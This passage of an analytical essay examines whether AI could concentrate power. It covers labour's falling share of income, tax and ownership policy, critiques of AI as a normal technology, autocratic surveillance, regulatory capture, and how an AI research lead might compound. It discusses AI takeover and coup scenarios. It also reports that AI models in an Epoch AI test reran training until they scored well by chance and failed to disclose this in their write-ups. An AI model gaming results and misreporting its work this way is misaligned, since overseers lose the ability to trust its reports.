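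One part of this explanation, the theory that rulers conceded the vote because they feared armed citizens, fits the evidence poorly, because countries with heavily armed populations are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per hundred people in 2007 and still needed NATO air power to remove Muammar al-Qaddafi. Studies also disagree about whether democracies are more innovative. Von Knebel looks mainly at transitions that rulers led or helped to bring about and leaves out revolutions, which favours explanations based on rulers' interests. Too few democracies have existed for long enough to separate one cause from another.

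Explaining why elites granted the vote also does not explain how they would take it back. Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, pointed out that retired and unemployed people vote in every democracy, so societies evidently value political equality for its own sake. Hadshar agreed that such values matter but did not want to rely on them, since only a minority of people live in democracies and AI-written media could very quickly change what people believe. Retired people have also had the advantage of living among voters who work, and there has not yet been a democracy where almost nobody works.

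### How far labour's share of income could fall

Much of this argument depends on human work losing most of its economic value. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026), by the American technology think tank ITIF, argues that this will not happen. It argues that displaced workers are unlikely to leave the labour market permanently, and that the tax base would erode only if labour's share of income fell dramatically and stayed low for many years.

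So far, the data do not show a collapse. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed on whether AI's displacement of workers is visible in economy-wide figures. It also cites the economist Matthew Rognlie, who attributed much of the earlier rise in capital's share of income to housing and companies' mark-ups rather than to machines.

Labour's share can also fall while wages rise. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would lower the share but raise average wages. In its model, wages peak at a labour share that depends only on the ratio of capital to labour, and automation raises wages as long as the actual share is above that level. Some sectors could still lose, and inequality would widen because a few people own most of the capital.

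*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models the extreme case, an economy where AI can do all valuable work, given enough computing power. AI takes over every task that growth depends on, such as producing energy or doing science, but people may keep some other jobs, perhaps in hospitality or live performance, because automating them would waste computing power. No worker earns more than it would cost to have AI do the same work, so wages stop rising with output.

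Suppose AI does every kind of work alongside people. Let H be the computing power needed to replace all human workers and Q the computing power that the economy has. Labour's share of income is then

H ÷ (H + Q).

Labour's share falls to 10 per cent when Q is nine times H, and approaches zero as Q grows further. If replacing each of the world's 8 billion people took 10¹⁵ operations a second, the middle figure in Forethought's range, H would be 8 × 10²⁴. Q would then have to reach about 7 × 10²⁵ for the share to fall to 10 per cent, which is about 700 times the computing power that Forethought expects the largest AI company to have in 2030. The share could fall sooner if AI needed less computation than a brain, but on these numbers it would not collapse as soon as AI could do everything.

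In Restrepo's model, workers as a group earn at least as much as before. If they did not, a representative group of them could leave, set up an economy without AI and earn their old wages. The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. It can fail if people must compete with AI for land or energy, although Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of both. Drago and Laine cite simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages plummet.

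So new jobs address the fear of mass poverty better than the fear of lost power, because people could have pleasant, well-paid jobs and still gain nothing by going on strike. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped working, whereas in the model their absence would have little effect.

Suppose labour's share of income falls from 60 to 10 per cent while the ownership of capital stays the same. Let w be the richest 1 per cent's share of labour income and c their share of capital income. Their share of all income goes from 0.6w + 0.4c to 0.1w + 0.9c, an increase of (c − w)/2. In the table, w is 10 per cent and c takes three values. These values are assumptions, because c depends heavily on whether one counts only company shares or also homes and other property.

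| Top 1%'s share of capital income | Their share of all income when labour gets 60% | Their share when labour gets 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18% | 28% |
| 40% | 22% | 37% |
| 50% | 26% | 46% |

In the middle row, everyone else's share falls from 78 to 63 per cent. If output grew by more than 24 per cent over the same period, they would still be richer on average than before. This is relative disempowerment, and many voters might not object to it.

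The illustration probably understates the change, because ownership would not stay fixed. The richest households can reinvest more of their income, and people who lost their wages might have to sell what they own. The illustration also leaves out control of capital. A small group that held the voting shares of the leading AI companies could direct far more capital than it owned.

### Elections that no longer decide much

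Hadshar does not expect a country like the United States to abolish the vote. In the scenario Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours, small groups within the parties still choose the candidates, but increasingly use AI systems to do it. Large technology companies run these systems and bias them towards candidates who approve of what the companies are doing. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete by promising state handouts, and the most generous offer wins. Voters go along with this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what the public believes, including about whether AI systems deserve rights.

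A gradual loss of public power is more plausible than a sudden end to elections, because no single step would provoke mass resistance. Von Knebel suggests that elites might keep providing basic services, as the Gulf monarchies do, and that such regimes could be very stable because people would support them.

But the public would have to lose more than its economic leverage. As long as votes are counted honestly, it can still elect someone who promises to break up the companies. To prevent this, the oligarchs would have to control who can stand for office or what voters know, in every party and for many elections in a row. That would be difficult if several AI companies with different interests competed for influence, and much easier if one company dominated. Hadshar considers the erosion of the public's ability to understand events central to the danger, and puts less weight on outright power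 grabs than Davidson does.

### Taxing and sharing the gains while voters have leverage

Voters have a great deal of power today and could use it to secure a share of AI's profits before their labour loses value. Hadshar expects governments to attempt some redistribution. But existing taxes would not be enough, because most governments rely heavily on taxing work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that the most a government can raise from labour taxes, as a fraction of output, approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent. For example, an average tax of 25 per cent on labour income raises 15 per cent of output when labour's share is 60 per cent, but only 2.5 per cent when it is 10 per cent.

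Korinek and Lockwood recommend shifting to taxes on consumption, which also reach people who live on their capital. They prove that, in their model, a constant 25 per cent consumption tax has the same effect as a 20 per cent tax on labour income plus a one-off 20 per cent levy on existing wealth. Governments could collect it through the sales and value-added taxes they already have. If AI systems later used most resources for purposes that didn't involve human consumption, governments would have to tax AI capital directly. In a simple version of the model, the best rate for that tax is the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 per cent a year.

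A consumption tax can pay for public services, but it does little to stop economic power from accumulating. An owner who reinvests every dollar pays almost no tax until they spend the money on consumption, and in the meantime they control more factories and data centres. Taxing AI capital earlier would slow this, but Korinek and Lockwood warn that it would also discourage investment.

A government that taxes its citizens needs them to be productive, but redistribution also makes citizens depend on the government's generosity. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution therefore moves the problem from the economy to the state, just as the state is losing its reasons to serve the public. This does not make redistribution a mistake, since the alternative could be destitution, but a payment that the legislature can cut every year gives people much less security than work that others need.

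Broad ownership of AI companies might give them more. Korinek and Lockwood discuss three ways to spread it:

- A sovereign wealth fund, through which the government buys stakes in AI companies and uses the returns for the public.
- Universal basic capital, which gives individuals their own holdings.
- Windfall clauses, in which companies promise in advance to share exceptional profits.

They list all three as preparatory measures, to adopt before AI displaces much labour. The main reason to act early is that a government that buys shares before AI transforms the economy gains when their value rises. If it waits, it must pay the higher price or confiscate wealth, and it may have less tax revenue to spend. In theory, a surprise one-off tax on existing capital would be more efficient than taxing its returns every year, but Korinek and Lockwood consider it impractical because of the fear of expropriation.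 Early purchases also work as insurance, because the returns are modest if AI disappoints and large if AI destroys the wages that the government used to tax.

Governments can also prepare by using taxes to steer companies towards technology that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. Korinek and Lockwood cite research by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz which finds that this stops working once labour has lost most of its value.

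Ownership also has weaknesses. A government-controlled wealth fund leaves citizens as dependent on the government as a cash benefit would. Individual holdings avoid this, but poor people may sell theirs, and a ban on selling would limit what owners could do with their holdings. Established owners can also lose influence when an economy grows quickly around new ones. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. Finally, shares have value only while courts protect small owners against large ones.

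Norway benefited from its fund because a working democracy set the terms before most of the money arrived. Other democracies could do the same with AI, but public support may form slowly. In Restrepo's model, if computing power is what limits automation, total wages keep rising throughout the transition, even as labour's share of income shrinks. Voters might then feel little need for a stake in AI companies during the years when they could most easily demand one.

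## The view that the danger is overstated or misplaced

A coup carried out with AI and a slow loss of public power both require AI to take over much of the work that rulers now need people to do. Some critics doubt that institutions will let this happen quickly. Others point out that citizens have AI too, and some think that talk of superintelligence mainly helps already powerful companies.

### Slow adoption as a check on power

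In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society profoundly. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products, which involves people and organisations changing how they work. They argue that different factors limit the speed of each stage, so a sudden improvement in models need not cause a sudden change outside the laboratory.

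Electrification is their main precedent. The benefits of electricity hardly appeared in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they rearranged their buildings around the production line, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. The company Epic sold hospitals a more complex tool for predicting sepsis, which used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as one of its inputs. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

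Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them, partly because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. Generals and tax authorities have similar reasons to control AI carefully. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, many people will keep jobs in which they can refuse an improper order.

They also argue that intelligence matters less than power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. In an interview quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025), Narayanan said that an AI system's power depends partly on where people deploy it, and that this environment "is something that we control". This is less reassuring about rulers misusing AI than about AI escaping human control, because a president who commands the army controls far more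 of that environment than a voter does.

Narayanan and Kapoor list power concentration, along with mass surveillance and democratic backsliding, among the risks that become more important if AI is a normal technology, though they think such risks are unlikely to be existential. They leave military AI out of their analysis, so their argument applies much more to offices and factories than to an automated army.

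### How the argument has fared in 2026

The economy has behaved much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), they cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who observed that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation.

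Narayanan offered an explanation in a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An AI agent that is right 70 per cent of the time might always succeed at the same 70 per cent of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably at any task. An employer can leave only the first kind to work alone on the tasks it can do.

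Software engineers adopted AI early, and their experience also supports the argument. Coding and debugging made up perhaps a third of their work, and the rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. Narayanan wrote in September that AI now produces nearly all the code at many companies, yet those companies still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. Even the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, accepts part of the argument. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity.

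Other expectations have been less accurate. In the July keynote, Narayanan said that AI seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries, apart from a few possible exceptions in narrow fields. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. That result is hard to reconcile with Narayanan's assessment, although it is consistent with his broader claim that AI does best where success is easy to verify, since a computer can check a proof.

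Narayanan and Kapoor also expected automation to play a gradually increasing role in AI research, without a sudden jump. The philosopher Dan Williams reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that, according to METR, Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025. He also reports that most of the current acceleration was probably due to AI. This is stronger evidence of a feedback loop than anyone had in August, although a near doubling of that rate is far from an intelligence explosion.

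Narayanan now says that the normal-technology framework applies unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. Narayanan went further in the September note, conceding that human control could break down if AI development became a fully closed loop, and calling such a loop a better target for regulation than computing thresholds. This is a large concession because many of the scenarios that worry Forethought begin with the full automation of AI research.

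Narayanan still doubts that such a loop would quickly transform the world, because many bottlenecks lie outside the laboratory. A new medical treatment often needs 10 to 15 years of clinical trials. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, disagrees. He argues in an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left humans very little chance of competing with it. He puts the chance of a superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year at one in three if nobody slows development.

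That number is a personal judgement, but the reply behind it is somewhat persuasive, because hacking and strategic planning don't have to wait for clinical trials. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They are concerned with people who misuse widely available models, and they want society to strengthen its defences. But an executive with exclusive access to a much better model wouldn't have to wait either, and might overcome those defences. Kapoor and Narayanan think publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. The executive's advantage would then be small, but only if the gap stays short.

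Slow adoption therefore protects best against dangers that require whole institutions to change, such as an automated army or a state that no longer needs workers. It protects much less against a small group whose AI is far ahead of everyone else's. It may also only postpone the change. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, observes that their best arguments dispute how fast and how far AI will transform society, but not the direction of the change.

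Several observations would count against Narayanan and Kapoor:

- An AI developer fully automates its research, and its influence on the wider economy or on government jumps within months.
- Armies hand important decisions to AI without long trials.
- AI clearly outperforms trained teams of people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that it would do neither, and both abilities would be useful to a plotter.

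People who expect a small group to gain a decisive advantage would have to reconsider if a company fully automated AI research, then grew at an ordinary pace for a couple of years with rivals close behind. The earliest test may come soon. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a November debate that Patel hosted, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo predicted superintelligence in 2027. The other debater, Ege Erdil, expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed. But Erdil also gives a high probability for a sceptic, about 20 per cent, to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

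### AI for citizens, and the errors of autocrats' AI

Ordinary people can use AI to check on those who govern them. The economist Lionel Page, in *AI and democracy* (2026), imagines assistants that compare a politician's claims with the evidence and with the politician's earlier statements. In 2016, activists in Brazil launched a project whose software, Rosie, searches legislators' expense claims and publishes the suspicious ones. Page also cites an experiment with about 3,000 participants, in which people who used AI to investigate political questions got better at telling true information from false. They gained about as much as people do from an ordinary web search. The experiment therefore suggests that AI informs voters, but it gives no reason to expect a bigger shift in power than search engines brought.

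Citizens have also used digital tools to remove their leaders. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026) describes how exposed corruption and news channels outside state control helped unseat a powerful incumbent in Hungary. Young protesters in Nepal and Bangladesh organised through smartphones and social media and forced their leaders from office. These cases are encouraging, but they are only indirect evidence about AI because the tools involved were mainly phones and social media.

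Feldstein and Joshi's figures on repression are less encouraging. The average country's score for digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and the number of countries above the average rose from 86 to 91 even though the average was higher. They consider AI a big factor, because falling costs let poorer governments buy surveillance that few could afford in 2021. The measure also covers internet shutdowns and censorship, which don't require AI, so it cannot show how much of the rise AI caused.

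A different argument concerns how well such surveillance works. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) describe an "autocrat's calibration dilemma". A system that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a risk score, and officials must choose the score at which they act. With a low threshold, they catch more opponents but also punish many innocent people, who may turn against the regime. Raising the threshold provokes less anger, but officials then miss real threats.

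The problem is severe because serious opponents are rare. Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of 10 million are organising against the government. The accuracy figures in this table are invented for illustration:

| System | Organisers caught | Organisers missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold: flags 90% of organisers and 1% of everyone else | 900 | 100 | about 100,000 |
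| High threshold: flags 50% of organisers and 0.1% of everyone else | 500 | 500 | about 10,000 |
| Better AI: flags 90% of organisers and 0.01% of everyone else | 900 | 100 | about 1,000 |

With the low threshold, more than 99 per cent of the people flagged are innocent, even though the system sounds accurate. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that better engineering cannot remove the dilemma. They are right that some trade-off will remain, but the last row shows that better AI could make it much smaller. It might not do so in practice, because citizens adapt by wearing masks, using coded language and moving to private chats, and officials manipulate the statistics their superiors use to judge them.

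In China, the dilemma becomes a problem of administration. Since March 2022, the internet regulator has required major platforms to file details of any recommendation algorithm that could affect public opinion or mobilise people, and to update the filing when the system changes. Beijing also sets stability targets, which encourage local officials to be too strict. If this provokes a backlash, the central government loosens control. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this cycle "threshold whiplash". Their example is the end of China's zero-covid policy. Local officials enforced harsh lockdowns for nearly three years, protests spread across the country in November 2022, and on 7 December Beijing announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules.

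The episode is good evidence that overreach can force an autocracy to retreat, though the Communist Party remained in power throughout. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the protesters objected to lockdowns rather than to mistaken predictions, and the economy was also under strain.

Those who fear extreme concentration can reply that much of the difficulty comes from having too few staff. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants to watch about 16 million people, or roughly one for every 60. Page argues that AI could let a state assign an agent to every citizen at a fraction of the cost. Such agents could also reduce false alarms. A police force cannot carefully investigate 100,000 suspects, but AI systems might read each person's messages and clear most of the innocent before any arrests.

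A backlash also matters only while a ruler needs the public, as Beijing did in 2022. A government that had automated its factories and police could tolerate a high rate of false alarms. The calibration dilemma therefore limits today's autocracies but would constrain such a government least.

It would count against Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument if a government expanded AI surveillance for years, stopped opposition movements early with few mistaken arrests, needed fewer police, and never had to reverse course suddenly. It would support their argument if the autocracies with the most advanced surveillance kept reversing course suddenly, or lost power to movements their systems failed to predict. Successful protests in China or Russia would be much stronger evidence than successful protests in Nepal.

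### Whether fear of AI strengthens AI companies

Some critics say the future danger distracts from power that companies already have. In *The Politics of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan argues that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. O'Sullivan calls this "a quasi-political forecast" with little basis in scientific consensus, and notes that those who warn most loudly are building the systems. According to the essay, once people accept that superintelligence is coming, they stop asking whether anyone should build it, and a small group of technologists decides the future.

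Émile Torres's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026) reaches a similar political conclusion from a different premise. It accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent, a complaint that becomes stronger if the warnings are true. O'Sullivan's suspicion about the forecast's source has become less convincing since 2025, because AI has advanced quickly and, as Williams points out, AI pioneers and successful forecasters outside the companies also take superintelligence seriously. But O'Sullivan's objection to leaving the decision with a few companies does not depend on the forecast being wrong.

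Governments can also benefit from talk of superintelligence. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, describes President Trump telling the United Nations General Assembly in September that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Sinha argues that such language misdirects public concern and derails policy. Leaders who describe AI as a race that only one side can win have an excuse to take more control of it.

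The most specific accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. If every developer needed a licence that cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue on it, while one with $50 million would spend 20 per cent. The large company could welcome the rule because it removes competitors. Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, accuses a handful of companies of using fear to lock everyone else out of the technology. In Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, an interviewer similarly argued to the AI safety researcher David Krueger that heavy regulation lets the firms with the best political connections concentrate power.

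In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading companies to slow how fast they improve their models. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported the call, and Demis Hassabis did so more cautiously. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes the proposal as dubious in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), whose title implies that Amodei expected it to fail. The executives' motives are difficult to establish, because competitors could agree to slow down as a cartel or because they are sincerely worried and would fall behind if they slowed down alone.

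Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI regulation could concentrate power even if regulators have good motives. If the main danger is an uncontrollable superintelligence, it makes sense to let only a few organisations hold powerful AI and to supervise them closely. But if the main danger is people using AI for their own ends, that policy makes that danger worse by reducing competition and giving those few organisations more power.

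Those who fear extreme concentration already accept much of this. Forethought warns about both AI executives and a single government programme, so it is hardly flattering the companies or arguing for trust in a central authority. A warning can also be true even if a company profits from it. But critics can fairly ask anyone who proposes a safety rule to show how it would limit the largest developers as well as their smaller rivals.

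Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research as policies that both sides support. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were still waiting for concrete federal action on these policies, so disagreement about superintelligence cannot be the only reason for the delay.

The accusation of regulatory capture would look weaker if leading companies supported rules that applied only to the largest developers and let outsiders block a release, and if new competitors kept entering the market after the rules took effect. It would look stronger if small developers closed, the leaders gained market share, and regulators did not enforce the limits on them. In that case, the rules would have helped concentrate power, even though some people supported them to prevent that.

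## Whether a lead in AI becomes lasting economic and military dominance

Kapoor and Narayanan are somewhat reassured by how closely other developers follow the leaders. Cotra argues that a lead of a few months, which hardly matters now, could become enormous once AI speeds up AI research. Two companies could stay the same number of months apart while the difference between their systems grew many times larger.

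### From a lead in time to a lead in ability

Let T be the leader's head start in years, and let s be the pace of progress compared with today's. The gap in ability, measured in years of progress at today's pace, is

s × T.

If progress were ten times as fast as it is today, a three-month lead would equal 2.5 years of progress at today's pace.

Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B, and research at each company becomes ten times as fast once its AI reaches a certain level. A reaches that level on 1 January and B on 1 April. In those three months A makes 2.5 years of progress and B makes 0.25, so the gap grows from 0.25 years to 2.5. Both companies then move at the same speed, and the gap stays at 2.5 years. If research keeps speeding up as each company's AI improves, the gap keeps growing.

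However, B is still only three months behind in time. If progress returns to its old pace, perhaps because the easier discoveries have run out, then three months later B trails A by only 0.25 years of progress at that pace. A's large lead in ability is therefore temporary unless A uses it to gain something that lasts, such as most of the world's new chips, a new class of weapon or access to B's computers. B could also catch up sooner by stealing A's model or hiring A's staff.

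### What chips and experiments do to the lead

The tenfold speed-up is a demanding assumption. AI can supply more research labour, but testing ideas still requires chips. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) contains a simple model of this limit, in which progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods. Labour and experiments matter equally for finding better methods, so if labour rises L-fold while the supply of chips for experiments stays on its old path, methods improve √L times as fast.

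Cotra's figures imply that better methods account for between half and two thirds of ordinary progress. Taking half, and assuming that training runs keep growing as before, the overall pace is

s = ½ + ½√L.

| Research labour compared with the start | Overall pace | Worth of a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 1 | 3 months |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 6 months |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 1.4 years |
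| 361 times | 10 | 2.5 years |

A company would need 361 times as much research labour to progress ten times as fast. If better methods account for two thirds of progress, it would need about 210 times as much. These figures are too low for a lasting speed-up, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner and the company then needs more labour to keep the same pace. Cotra guesses that Anthropic, after several months of faster progress, might need about ten times its old research labour to go twice as fast.

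The model may still overstate the leader's advantage, because it assumes that extra labour can make up for missing experiments without limit. If some methods can only be tested in a very large training run, a million AI researchers would have to wait for the result just as a hundred would. But good researchers may find ways to test ideas with less compute. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, think the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and they want experiments to settle it.

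A follower can also make up for less advanced AI with more chips. In Cotra's model, a company with four times as many chips for experiments finds better methods as fast as a rival with four times as much research labour. A company with the best AI but few chips could lose its lead to a slightly less advanced one that owns more data centres.

### How far AI has automated AI research

The most direct measurement of the pace comes from a small METR team that spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team examined the performance of released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It found the near doubling in the pace of progress that Williams reports. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks,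 and falls to 1.4 times with other companies' models included. The team tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

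OpenAI publishes more detail about what its agents can do alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 18 November, groups research tasks by how long a person would need for them. EconoTimes (2026), in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, gives the main results:

| Task | Estimated share that agents finished without human help |
|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
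| Four to eight hours of human work | 35% in October, up from 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs | 79%, August to October |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25%, August to October |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they give to agents, so the rise does not measure ability alone. In an earlier report from September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning was a tiny part of the agents' output. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and says computing power may matter more as other limits ease.

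The two companies' staff seem to value their AI very differently. Anthropic employees told their company informally that internal models made them about 12 times as productive. With L = 12, the formula above gives a pace of 2.2, close to METR's estimate. In a hypothetical survey, the median OpenAI researcher would give up 40 per cent of the team's headcount to keep its coding agents. Taken literally, this means the agents multiply labour by 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, which gives a pace of only 1.15. Neither survey measures productivity well, but the estimated lead depends heavily on whom one asks. A three-month head start is worth almost seven months of ordinary progress at a pace of 2.2 and about three and a half months at 1.15.

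Epoch AI tested whether AI could do a whole research project by itself (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. It compared their techniques with one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

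GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after Epoch AI accounted for how much the model's method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and neither write-up properly disclosed this. Newer models still could not match the human technique's gain, even though their training data probably included the published paper, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

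The test covered one technique and a budget of a few thousand dollars per model, and companies can spend far more on their internal agents. But other evidence also suggests that AI is much better at helping with research than at doing it alone. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares companies' internal data with forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks. One forecast implied that by September AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. Naam puts OpenAI's actual figure at less than a hundredth of that, or about 12 minutes. One reason for such differences, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, is that most benchmarks test narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify.

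METR's finding and Epoch AI's are compatible, because AI can make a team much faster without being able to replace it, as spreadsheets did for accountants. METR's estimate is more relevant to the size of a lead, and it suggests that Anthropic now makes about as much progress in three months as it would have made in six at the old pace. The hundredfold increase in labour in the table probably requires AI that can do most of the research alone, and Epoch AI's test shows no sign of that yet. That could change quickly, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

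### How quickly AI spreads to others

The gap between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed small for about two years. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the best models that companies sell, and further behind those that companies have not released. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, observes that the recent acceleration shows up only when one counts internal models, so comparisons of public models may make the field look closer than it is.

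Existing AI abilities also get cheaper quickly. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 this year would cost $77 next year and $6 the year after. The estimate covers the cost of using a model, which can fall at a different rate from the cost of training one.

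Many customers are content with a cheaper model that is slightly behind the best. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting open-weight Chinese models because they were cheap and easy to customise and worked well. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. But these companies' choices are reassuring about dominance, because they mean that having the best model is not enough for American AI companies to keep even their domestic customers.

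This spread makes it very hard to monopolise any one ability for long. A model that can find flaws in banking software will soon have cheap imitators, which banks can use to repair the flaws. The spread gives less protection against a leader that keeps advancing. Methods spread when employees change jobs, competitors study published papers or spies copy files, all of which take time. If a method takes six months to leak, it arrives half a year out of date at today's pace of progress, but the equivalent of five years out of date if progress is ten times faster.

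### Costs, customers and chips

Training costs favour large companies because a developer pays the same amount upfront whether it has a thousand customers or a billion. Suppose training a model costs $10 billion and each task it performs costs another five cents. A company that sells a trillion tasks has an average cost of six cents, while a rival that sells 100 billion has an average cost of 15 cents. The larger company can charge ten cents and make a healthy profit, but the rival would lose money overall if it matched that price.

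A lead in AI can reinforce itself, a pattern economists call increasing returns. Revenue buys chips, which train better models, which bring in more revenue. Users generate data that helps with the next model. A company can also use its best AI for research. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) includes global scalability among the features that could set AI apart from earlier automation. A company can run the same model for customers anywhere, while a railway serves only the places along its track.

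So far these advantages have not produced a monopoly. A leading model becomes obsolete within months, so the leader has to keep paying for new ones, and each generation gives rivals another chance to catch up. Anyone can run an open-weight model without paying to train it. When products are as interchangeable as ChatGPT and Claude, competition holds prices down.

A larger lead in ability would weaken that competition. If costs fall 13-fold with each year of progress, a rival 0.25 years of progress behind has costs about 13^0.25 = 1.9 times the leader's, so the leader can charge nearly twice its own costs before customers would do better with the rival. With a lead of 2.5 years of progress, the ratio is 13^2.5, or about 600. That ratio is probably too high, because part of the 13-fold fall comes from cheaper chips, and faster AI research would not speed up chip improvements as much. Customers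 could also go back to human workers if the price rose too far. Still, the leader could earn very large profits on every task that rivals' AI did badly or not at all.

Dependence on chip suppliers partly limits the power of AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic do not manufacture their own chips, and a new chip factory takes years to build. When an AI company becomes very profitable, Nvidia, TSMC and the cloud companies can take part of the gain by raising prices, or they can sell to its rivals. A government with authority over these suppliers can cut the company off. A leader would escape this dependence only if it secured enough chips before anyone grew alarmed, or if its AI found ways to do far more with the chips it already had. Companies that have both leading models and their own data centres, such as Google, are less exposed, though Google still relies on outside manufacturers.

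Measured by current revenue, no AI company is close to economic dominance. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to The Wall Street Journal. That is 0.04 per cent of world output, a fifteenth of Amazon's share. To reach 10 per cent of today's world output, OpenAI's revenue would have to grow 240-fold. That would take five years if it tripled every year and almost eight if it doubled, and other companies and governments could use those years to respond.

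But revenue could be a poor warning sign, because the leader might not sell its best AI. It could use the AI to design drugs, trade securities or develop weapons, and outsiders would see little change in its sales until those projects succeeded. Cotra wants rules that would require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company.

### Superior AI against nuclear weapons

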